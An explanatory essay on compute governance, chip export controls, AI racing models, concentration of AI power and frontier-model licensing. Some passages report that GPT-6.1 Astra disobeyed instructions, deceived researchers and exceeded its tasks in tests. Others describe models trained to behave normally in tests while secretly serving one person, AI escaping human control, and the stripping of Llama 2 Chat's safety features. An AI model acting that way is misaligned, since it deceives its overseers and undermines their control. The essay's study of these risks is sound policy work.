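Compute governance means using control over chips and data centres to observe, steer or restrict AI development. It relies on a concentrated supply chain because a government can find out how many advanced chips exist, and influence who gets them, if nearly all of them come from a few factories. Many AI governance researchers therefore find the industry's dependence on TSMC and ASML useful, and competition law can do little about that dependence. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for compute governance. Its 19 authors came from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, and disagreed about which of the policies they described would be desirable.

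### Four properties of compute

Developing AI takes compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues rate each on four properties that make an input easier to govern.

| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
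| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Compute is detectable because a large training run needs a large building and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, so its owner needs permits and a big grid connection, and satellites can usually see the site. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. But finding a building doesn't reveal what runs inside it, and most large data centres do ordinary computing.

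Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut off a user's access, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also quantifiable, since officials can count chips and look up their speed. This lets a rule apply above a definite amount of compute, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of a company's talent.

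The concentrated supply chain makes the other three properties practical on a world scale, because officials can count chips as they leave the factory instead of searching for them after sale. A factory able to make these chips is also far harder to hide than the chips themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes following each AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a controlled facility, which is feasible because TSMC does most of the packaging.

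These properties help regulators oversee training much more than use. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival. Someone who steals or downloads the finished model can run it where regulators are unlikely to look. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that rules on AI use are necessary but can't prevent the worst harms without rules on AI development.

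### What a government could do with them

Sastry and colleagues group the possible uses of compute governance under visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is developing advanced AI. Developers could report large training runs, and cloud companies could report customers who rent enough compute for one. Cloud companies already record how many hours each customer uses their chips, for billing. They may also be able to tell training from inference without reading a customer's data, because a model serving the public causes constant internet traffic, while a training run mostly reads data stored nearby.

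Allocation means changing who gets compute. The US and UK governments have programmes that give researchers computing time, and a government could favour projects such as defences against cyberattacks or pandemics. The quickest way is to pay for time on commercial clouds, though Sastry and colleagues warn that this can reinforce the power of the largest providers. They also describe a much more drastic idea, in which a public reserve would buy part of each chip order and hold it back if AI were advancing too fast for society to adapt.

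Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations. A cloud company could cut off a developer that skipped a required safety audit. Chips could carry a digital licence that expires unless a regulator renews it, or be designed not to start a very large job until several parties approve, as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues call such built-in controls highly speculative and point out that an attacker could exploit a remote off switch.

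### How a training threshold works

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. The usual estimate for a language model is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

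6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

An H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Sastry and colleagues assume that a training run achieves 30% of that speed, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At that rate, a single chip would need about 3,800 years to finish the run, and a cluster of 20,000 would need about 70 days. Renting the cluster would cost about $190 million at the early 2024 price they use, $5.60 per chip-hour.

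That excludes the cost of staff, failed runs and earlier experiments. In 2024, even companies with budgets of billions of dollars waited months or years for large chip orders. Hardly any university or start-up could have attempted such a run, so a threshold at this level would have affected almost no one.

The same 20,000-chip run is now small for a frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the run would have needed little more than 1% of them. It exceeds the EU's legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations but is below California's threshold of 10²⁶, which the same chips would take about 195 days to reach.

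### Which instruments exist today

Since 2022, the United States has adopted several of these instruments, then dropped or rewritten many of them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share safety test results. It also required owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' locations, and called for identity checks on foreigners who rented enough compute for a training run of that size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

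Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Their main purpose is to hold back a rival country. The controls limit who gets compute, but they don't require permitted buyers to use the chips more carefully.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, has changed course several times. In October 2024 it let data centres apply for approval in advance, though they might have to describe their customers in detail, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a global licensing system for AI chips. Four months later, under a new president, it announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy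 for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then relaxed the controls on China itself. BIS had presumed that it would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips there, but it now decides case by case.

Renting chips was a long-standing gap in export controls. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence to buy advanced chips, as BIS confirmed in May 2026 in guidance summarised in Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*. Yet ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used a Singaporean subsidiary to rent more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway from Nscale, a British cloud company, according to Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), export controls rely on officials being able to check how buyers use chips after the sale and to block access through clouds,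 but provide no way to do either.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses renting. BIS (2026) says its purpose is to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, which would need about five years for the 70-day training run above.

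The rule also requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to "perform robust due diligence on their customers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Cloud companies therefore have to check some customers today, but for Chinese ownership rather than dangerous training runs.

### Who gains when a chokepoint survives

A regulator who works through a few companies has a reason to want their number to stay small. Barnett calls the concentration of the chip supply chain "a governance asset that should be actively preserved". Akimitsu, by contrast, sees the concentrated layers as a strategic weakness for the whole AI economy, one that governments can reduce by paying for capacity elsewhere. According to Sastry and colleagues, the US and the EU have each put about $50 billion into chipmaking.

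To count new chips, regulators need production to be concentrated in a few factories, but they don't need one company to dominate chip design. If AMD won half of Nvidia's customers, officials could still count most of both companies' chips at TSMC. Antitrust action against Nvidia would therefore do very little harm to compute governance. New factories in the US or Europe would complicate the counting, but Barnett's minimum demand is only that chipmaking equipment stay in countries likely to accept inspection.

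Nuclear export controls suggest that compute governance doesn't require a single supplier. Sastry and colleagues note that each good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, yet the controls have helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because radioactivity helps inspectors find nuclear material at a border, and chips emit nothing similar.

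Compute governance and competition policy conflict over cloud computing. Barnett recommends limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steering them to remote access, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres that officials can track. A start-up that wanted to own its chips would have to rent from a hyperscaler, which is the dependence that competition critics complain about. Barnett also expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as they grow richer. The largest clouds belong to such companies, so his plan would send more business to firms that may later resist the regulator.

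The November 2026 rule requires sellers to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a risk of diversion to China. Buyers headquartered in the US can qualify for an exclusion if the seller submits a report. A Malaysian cloud company must wait for a licence, while Microsoft may be able to fill a nearby data centre without one. There may be good security reasons for this distinction, but it already gives American hyperscalers an advantage over local rivals.

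Restrictions on Chinese customers can also hurt new cloud companies outside China. ByteDance's subsidiary provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, and Morales reports that the deal helped Nscale win contracts worth billions from Anthropic and Microsoft. A small cloud company that loses such a customer may never grow large enough to compete with the hyperscalers.

Suppliers can also police their customers without a law. In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A cloud company with no comparable alternative has to accept such terms or risk losing its supply. The temptation to cheat is strong, since racks of Nvidia's B300 chips were selling for up to $2.8 million on the black market (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas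 cloud AI GPU rentals for China*).

Broader customer checks would give the hyperscalers similar power over AI developers. To approve a large training run, a cloud company would have to know its size and timing, and the customer may compete with the cloud company's own AI lab. The cloud company could use that information in its own planning or delay approval. There is no evidence that any cloud company has done this. Sastry and colleagues worry more that a cloud company would approve too much because it wants the rental income. They suggest that regulators set the conditions and cloud companies only apply them. That would help with both problems, although the cloud company would still see the customer's information.

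### Warnings and guardrails

Sastry and colleagues' warnings about centralised power mostly concern the state. A government with authority over large amounts of compute could suppress dissent or entrench existing inequalities, and companies could try to capture that authority for their own ends. Anyone who could veto large training runs would have enormous power over technical progress. A regulator's files on frontier developers would also attract spies, and staff who left the regulator to join a company could take competitors' secrets with them.

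They propose five guardrails:

- Leave out small-scale computing and chips not made for AI. Data-centre AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.
- Use methods that protect privacy, such as a proof that a training run complied with the rules that reveals nothing else about it.
- Keep controls on compute for harms too large to compensate afterwards.
- Review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
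- Limit the regulator's powers in law, with court review, protection for whistleblowers and public reports.

These limits are sensible for a government, but none of them deals directly with a cloud company that competes with the customers it has to check.

### Cheaper training and longer thinking

Compute governance works best when a dangerous model takes many chips to train, and better algorithms reduce that number every year. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 20,000 chips and 70 days to train now, then in two years training an equally capable one over the same 70 days would take about 2,200 chips at the slow rate and about six at the fast rate. Because the estimates vary so widely, a regulator can hardly know how long a threshold will remain useful.

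Sastry and colleagues reply that the most advanced models will keep improving too. As long as more compute produces better models, the best ones will come from the few developers with the most chips, and regulators can watch those developers. Society can also prepare defences before an ability becomes cheap. This is a good answer when the danger comes from having a better model than everyone else, as in a race for military advantage. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a model that can help design a pathogen remains dangerous after a better model appears.

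Some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than a thousandth of the main threshold in the 2023 executive order. The order therefore set a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Small changes after training can also matter. Researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

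A threshold based on training compute also misses the compute people use later to run the model. "Reasoning" models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer, and a user can run a model many times and keep the best result. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can therefore have very different capabilities. A regulator could monitor inference too, but that would mean watching how customers use AI, which is far more intrusive than counting a few training runs. Barnett adds that very heavy inference might still require large clusters that regulators already monitor, which would narrow the gap.

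Training is also spreading over several sites. In *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, Shilov (2026) reports that limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips beyond single data centres. The 2023 order covered only clusters housed in one data centre, whereas the November 2026 rule counts together data centres that operate as one. Regulators will easily find Google's sites however many there are, but they would have much more trouble finding a training run split among dozens of clusters, each too small to notice. Sastry and colleagues considered massively decentralised training technically infeasible in 2024, but Barnett reports that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing more efficient ways to train across separate sites.

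Regulators could respond by lowering their thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that tracking individual chips would still work, but controls on chip factories would become less effective. Nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips today because it would be too large and complex. If simpler chips were enough to train a dangerous model, many more companies could make them, and it would be hard to keep exempting small users.

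## Do safety researchers think fewer developers would be safer?

Safety researchers disagree about how many companies should train frontier models. Some would prefer very few, because competing developers have a reason to skimp on safety. Others worry more about what a single dominant developer, or a government allied with it, could do with advanced AI. This question is separate from how many chip factories there should be, though having few factories makes compute easier to regulate.

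Many experts take both racing and concentrated power seriously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, lists concentrated power as a risk in itself and describes racing as making every other risk worse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 AI experts in late 2025. If nobody took new precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at about 17% from competitive racing and 18% from centralised power. With practical, affordable precautions, those estimates fell to 7% and 11%. The experts apparently expect ordinary policy to reduce the risk from racing more than the risk from concentrated power, although they may have imagined different policies. The survey counted a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, so the percentages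 look more alarming than they should.

### A race in which caution is costly

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the case for few developers into a simple mathematical game in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

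How much safety a team gives up depends on how much it minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, so a large *μ* means skill matters much more than skimping on safety.

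Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Each of the *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra chance of winning is worth the difference, *se*. But the team also makes its own victory more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

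*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the teams take full precautions if the formula gives a higher value. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win, so its carelessness is less likely to matter.

Armstrong and his co-authors also work out what happens when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest always wins, but a close rival forces it to cut precautions. To overtake a leader that is ahead by Δ in capability, the runner-up would have to reduce its safety to *s* − Δ. The runner-up gives up when winning that way is worth no more than losing, which happens once *s* falls to Δ/*e*. With *e* = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 can therefore keep a safety level of at most 0.2 without being overtaken.

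The table gives the risk of disaster that their formulas produce when *μ* = 1.

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Fewer teams and less enmity between them each reduce the risk, while knowledge of the teams' capabilities increases it. That last result is about capabilities, so it is not an argument against publishing safety tests.

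Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. Competition law often works against this. Microsoft's stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, give it less reason to care which one wins. If the two developers also came to care less about which of them won, the race would become safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but a competition authority could see the same change as a loss of rivalry.

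### Where the racing model gives a different answer

More teams can also make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. At that level of enmity, five teams become safer than two only once the risk has fallen to about 5%. With less enmity (*e* = 0.1), five teams become safer while the risk is still about 26%.

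The model also makes the strong assumptions that one winner takes everything, safety only slows a team down, and there are no regulators or customers. In reality, customers will pay more for an AI system that does what they ask. In the model, a team without rivals takes full precautions because it has nothing to gain from speed, but a real monopolist might be careless to save money or because it misjudged the danger. The model also counts any AI that works as intended as a success, even if its owner uses it to overthrow a government.

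Another argument for having few developers is that each additional one adds risk, even without a race. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of building a system that escapes human control, and one such system is enough to cause a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the total risk is 5% with one developer, 23% with five and 40% with ten. But developers use similar methods, so their failures would probably be related, and the total would rise more slowly. The number of dangerous systems also matters more than the number of companies. A monopolist that built ten dangerous systems could create as much risk as ten developers that built one each.

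### Does rivalry make companies less careful?

There is little direct evidence on this, but OpenAI has acknowledged the pressure in its policy. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to announce any such change. A rival's weaker safeguards could therefore lead OpenAI to lower its own standards, much as in the racing model.

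Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Monoliths* that developers who expect the winner to take most of the market have reasons to test too little and under-report risks. The researchers don't measure whether this happens. Several of them work for Martian, which sells software that sends each request to the most suitable model, so they have a commercial interest in customers using many models. They propose a market with thousands of specialised models, the opposite of the mergers that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman recommend.

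Despite intense competition, OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, however, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

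So competition does not force every unsafe model onto the market. But caution was easy in this case, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI also gave up fairly little with the decision, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before, so it already had new products to sell.

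Outsiders also rarely learn about models that narrowly passed a company's tests because a rival was about to launch. One cancelled release can't show how often that happens, or whether OpenAI would have been more careful without rivals. It would help to know whether developers test their models for less time when a competitor's launch is near.

### How a small group could seize power

The case against having few developers starts from what their owners might do with AI that works as intended. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove one of the main obstacles to seizing a country. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse.

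They describe three ways in which AI could make that cooperation unnecessary:

- **Loyal AI workforces.** A president who orders troops to ignore an election result risks a mutiny. If AI systems that obey only the president have replaced the troops, there may be nobody left to refuse.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone inside a developer could train a model to behave normally in tests while secretly serving one person. The army or the civil service might then adopt it. If AI systems did most AI research, they could pass the loyalty on to later models without any human noticing.
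- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into computer networks. They could run a huge number of copies, which would give them a large expert staff with nobody in it to alert the public.

Having several developers helps most against exclusive access, because nobody has the only system of its kind. It helps less against hidden loyalties, because competitors have the skill and motive to expose them but usually can't inspect one another's models. It may not help at all against a loyal workforce, since a government could buy obedient AI from five competing companies. Davidson and his co-authors therefore also want rules that forbid AI systems from assisting a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the most powerful systems for several independent bodies.

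*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful test for arguments like this. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentrated power has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nothing corrects it. The coup argument does this fairly well, because it explains how AI could remove an existing check, people's ability to refuse. But the scenario is still hypothetical, and it requires AI reliable enough to run much of an army or a ministry. GPT-6.1 Astra disobeyed its own developer, so it would have been poorly suited to that role. Plotters who gave such a system control of weapons might lose power to it, so a coup attempt could also increase the risk that people lose control of AI.

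### Losing power without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power even if nobody tried to take it from them. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they need people. American consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to keep the security forces content.

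As AI systems take over this work, companies and governments will have less reason to care what people want. A company that insists on close human supervision will be slower than its competitors and may lose business to them. States face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and his co-authors compare the result to countries funded by oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it has remained a stable democracy despite large oil revenues. Democratic institutions that are strong before the oil money arrives may survive it.

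In this argument, the pressure comes from competition among the companies and states that use AI, so the number of developers is not central. Merging OpenAI and Anthropic would not remove that pressure. Successful antitrust action could even increase it by making AI cheaper; in Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist's high prices slow the replacement of workers.

Relying on the state to share out the wealth also has a drawback, because citizens who live on government payments have less leverage than those whose taxes the government needs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the economy AI accounts for, taxing the revenue it generates, and requiring people to oversee important decisions. They consider limits on AI mostly temporary fixes that won't work unless many countries adopt them, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

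*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The political side of the argument seems more doubtful, because people would probably notice mass unemployment while they could still vote, and might elect governments that slow the process. Kulveit and his co-authors reply that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence voters and politicians. That is plausible, but the outcome would then depend on a political contest that people could win.

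### One Western project or several?

Forethought, the research organisation that later published *AI-Enabled Coups*, examined proposals for the most extreme form of concentration in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). These proposals would combine Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work as well as people can.

A single project would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. It would also have much more compute than any one company. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American developers together used about three and a half times as much as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. A larger lead over China could give the United States time to slow down when AI became dangerous. But China might respond by combining its own projects, and a government that had justified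 the merger as a way to beat China could find it politically hard to pause.

The effect on security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but spies would try harder to steal its models. Competition can also improve safety, since companies examine one another's products and publish safety research to look responsible.

The effect on power is clearer. With no Western rival, a single project would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have less capable AI. Fewer outside experts would be able to discover hidden loyalties in its systems, and the project would probably work more closely with the US government. Its founders could write checks and balances into its rules, but Forethought doubts that a project with so much power would follow them. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation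 would do more harm than good.

That conclusion depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI, which the Forethought researchers put below 10%. Suppose a single project would cut the risk of losing control by a fifth but raise the risk of a seizure of power from 5% to 10%, and that both outcomes are equally bad. The project would then add 5 percentage points of risk, while removing 2 points for someone who puts the risk of losing control at 10% and 10 points for someone who puts it at 50%. People who agree on a single project's effects can therefore disagree about whether to create one.

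Forethought also proposes ways to limit a leading developer's power without breaking it up. Governments could require it to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also require it to sell rival developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Competition authorities sometimes impose similar duties on a dominant firm that controls something its rivals need. But if more companies held the weights, theft and misuse could become easier. Another option is a central project that only trains and tests the basic models, while private companies adapt them and compete to sell them.

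Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers an AGI project run by several governments, which might reduce the danger that one country's leaders would control it. Forethought has no current plans to continue the line of research behind most of the series.

### Two fears of concentrated power

Competition critics and the safety researchers who fear concentrated power worry about some of the same companies. But the critics give chipmakers and cloud companies a central role, whereas the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues held developers and governments mainly responsible for AI risks and assigned compute suppliers comparatively little responsibility. Safety researchers also worry about heads of state and, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a process that nobody directs.

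The feared harms differ in scale and timing. Critics point to dependence, high prices and political influence, some of which exist today. A permanent dictatorship would be far worse, but it requires AI that nobody has yet built. The harms also call for different tools. A competition authority can spend ten years proving that a company abused its position, then fine it and make it change its behaviour. After a successful coup, there might be no independent authority left to bring a case, so safeguards against a coup have to work in advance.

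The greatest difference is over the power of the state. Critics mostly want governments to restrain companies and worry that governments will be too weak to do it. Marciniak, for instance, warns that dependence on a few chip and cloud suppliers can limit a state's ability to maintain essential services and enforce its own rules. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that the state could become too strong, because a president with an obedient AI army would not need a technology company's political influence.

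Both groups nevertheless want several centres of power and outsiders who can challenge them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a paper about AI agents, combines the two concerns in its ethics statement, which presents safeguards against the consolidation of technological power as a condition of long-term safety. Marciniak adds that a competing product is not enough if the people affected by a decision can't understand it or get it reviewed.

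More competitors would not always satisfy both competition authorities and safety researchers. If ten companies competed to sell obedient AI systems to one president, that might please a competition authority but alarm researchers who study coups. Researchers who fear a race between developers might find a single developer under strict independent supervision reassuring, even if it overcharged its customers.

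## Would licensing entrench the largest AI developers?

Licensing is one of the strictest forms of supervision safety researchers have proposed. A developer would need official permission before releasing a powerful model, and perhaps before training one. The usual objection is that the leading companies would get permission easily and newcomers would not, so licensing would also protect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from competition.

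### What would need a licence

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the idea of licensing famous. In May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that an American or global agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke the licence, as Cheddar's *ChatGPT's chief testifies before Congress* reported. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) shows that he also wanted models to pass specific tests before release, such as whether they can copy themselves and escape onto the internet, and wanted independent experts to audit compliance. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* notes that this oversight would focus on the few companies able to train such models, including OpenAI.

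Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea in more detail. Its 24 authors came from universities, research institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and did not all endorse every claim. One was Anton Korinek, the economist who warned that the market for the best models tends towards natural monopoly.

Anderljung and colleagues would require a licence only for highly capable general-purpose models that might threaten public safety on a large scale. Such a model might help a non-expert make a biological weapon, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks or evade human control. Fines punish a company after it breaks a rule, which is little use if the result is a pandemic. Governments therefore require permission in advance for passenger aircraft, medicines and nuclear power stations, and Anderljung and colleagues apply the same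 reasoning to AI.

A licence to release a model would resemble drug approval, in that the developer would have to show that it had met set safety standards. A licence to develop a model would come earlier. Anderljung and colleagues give two reasons for it: thieves can steal a model before its release, and a company can use a model internally without ever releasing it. The developer might have to prove that its security was good enough and assess the risks before starting a training run. One precedent is that experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them.

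Anderljung and colleagues did not say which agency should grant the licences, and they thought licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive. They also warned that regulation can strengthen incumbents and said lawmakers should design it to prevent this. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, now before the US Congress, would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department grant the licences. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as a full licensing regime, in which advanced models would need approval before release.

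Licensing could protect the leading developers through compliance costs, delay and official discretion, standards modelled on their existing practices, and limits on open-weight models. Each problem needs its own remedy, because fixing one may not fix another.

### What compliance costs a small developer

Much of the cost of complying with a licensing rule would be fixed, because testing a model for dangerous abilities costs about the same whether it has a million users or a billion. Nobody knows what the total would be, but if testing, security, audits and lawyers cost every licensed developer $20 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance. One with $50 million would spend 40%, and would probably close or sell itself to a larger company.

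An exemption with a high enough revenue threshold removes most of this difference. If the law covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, a $20 million cost is less than 4% of any covered developer's revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft federal law that would cover only developers with revenue above $50 million. At that threshold, a $20 million cost would again be 40% of revenue, though the draft's duties would presumably be cheaper to meet than a licence.

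Exemptions also create a jump in costs at the threshold. A developer whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million must pay the whole $20 million, which is two-fifths of its profit if its profit margin is 10%. It might delay growing, or sell itself to a company already above the threshold. Lawmakers could phase the duties in. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller organisations, which would cost taxpayers money but would keep a small developer with a dangerous model under supervision.

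Revenue is also a poor measure of the compliance burden on a newcomer that wants to compete at the frontier. Such a company may have hardly any revenue and still spend $1 billion a year on compute, in which case compliance adds 2% to that spending. An economist interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, said the worry about regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". That is a good argument where companies train frontier models from scratch, since the price of chips has already kept small firms out. It does not apply to a company that adapts someone else's open-weight model for hospitals, which a badly drafted definition could also classify as a frontier developer.

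So the cost argument is strong against a licence that applies to everyone and fairly weak against one with a high exemption.

### What happened under EU data protection law

The best evidence that a well-meant technology rule can favour large firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in the EU in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supply them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the regulation's first week, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors, and concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook accounting for the rise.

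Christian Peukert and colleagues found much the same in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), which followed more than 110,000 websites until six months after the law took effect. Nearly all suppliers lost business, but Google lost relatively less, so its market share grew.

Small suppliers' inability to afford lawyers was only part of the explanation, because the websites were also choosing whom to keep. A website that could get into trouble over its suppliers' conduct had a reason to prefer well-known ones. Similarly, a hospital worried about its legal position might buy from OpenAI because nobody would blame it for doing so. But an official licence could also help unknown developers, by assuring the hospital that their models had passed the same tests as OpenAI's.

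The GDPR results don't transfer easily to licensing. The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, including very small ones, while a frontier licence might cover ten companies. The overall 17% rise in concentration that Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg measured had also faded by the end of 2018, although it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators had watched most closely. The GDPR studies make it hard to dismiss entrenchment as a theoretical worry, but the 17% figure is not a reliable forecast for AI.

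### Delay and official discretion

Waiting for a licence costs a developer money even if the application is free. A start-up with one model and enough cash for a year spends a quarter of that cash during a three-month review, while a large developer can keep selling its existing models. But if every new model waits three months, the delay need not shorten any developer's lead, because rival models wait too. Newcomers lose most when their reviews take longer than their competitors', so the regulator's discretion matters more than the average delay.

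Opponents of licensing cite the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an airline in the United States. *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) points out that in 40 years the board never approved a new trunk carrier, meaning a major long-distance airline. But the board had to decide whether the public needed another airline, which gave existing airlines an opening to argue that it didn't. A safety regulator would instead decide whether a model was dangerous. Its officials would still have a reason to be slow, because the public would blame them for approving a disastrous model but would hardly notice if they delayed a useful one.

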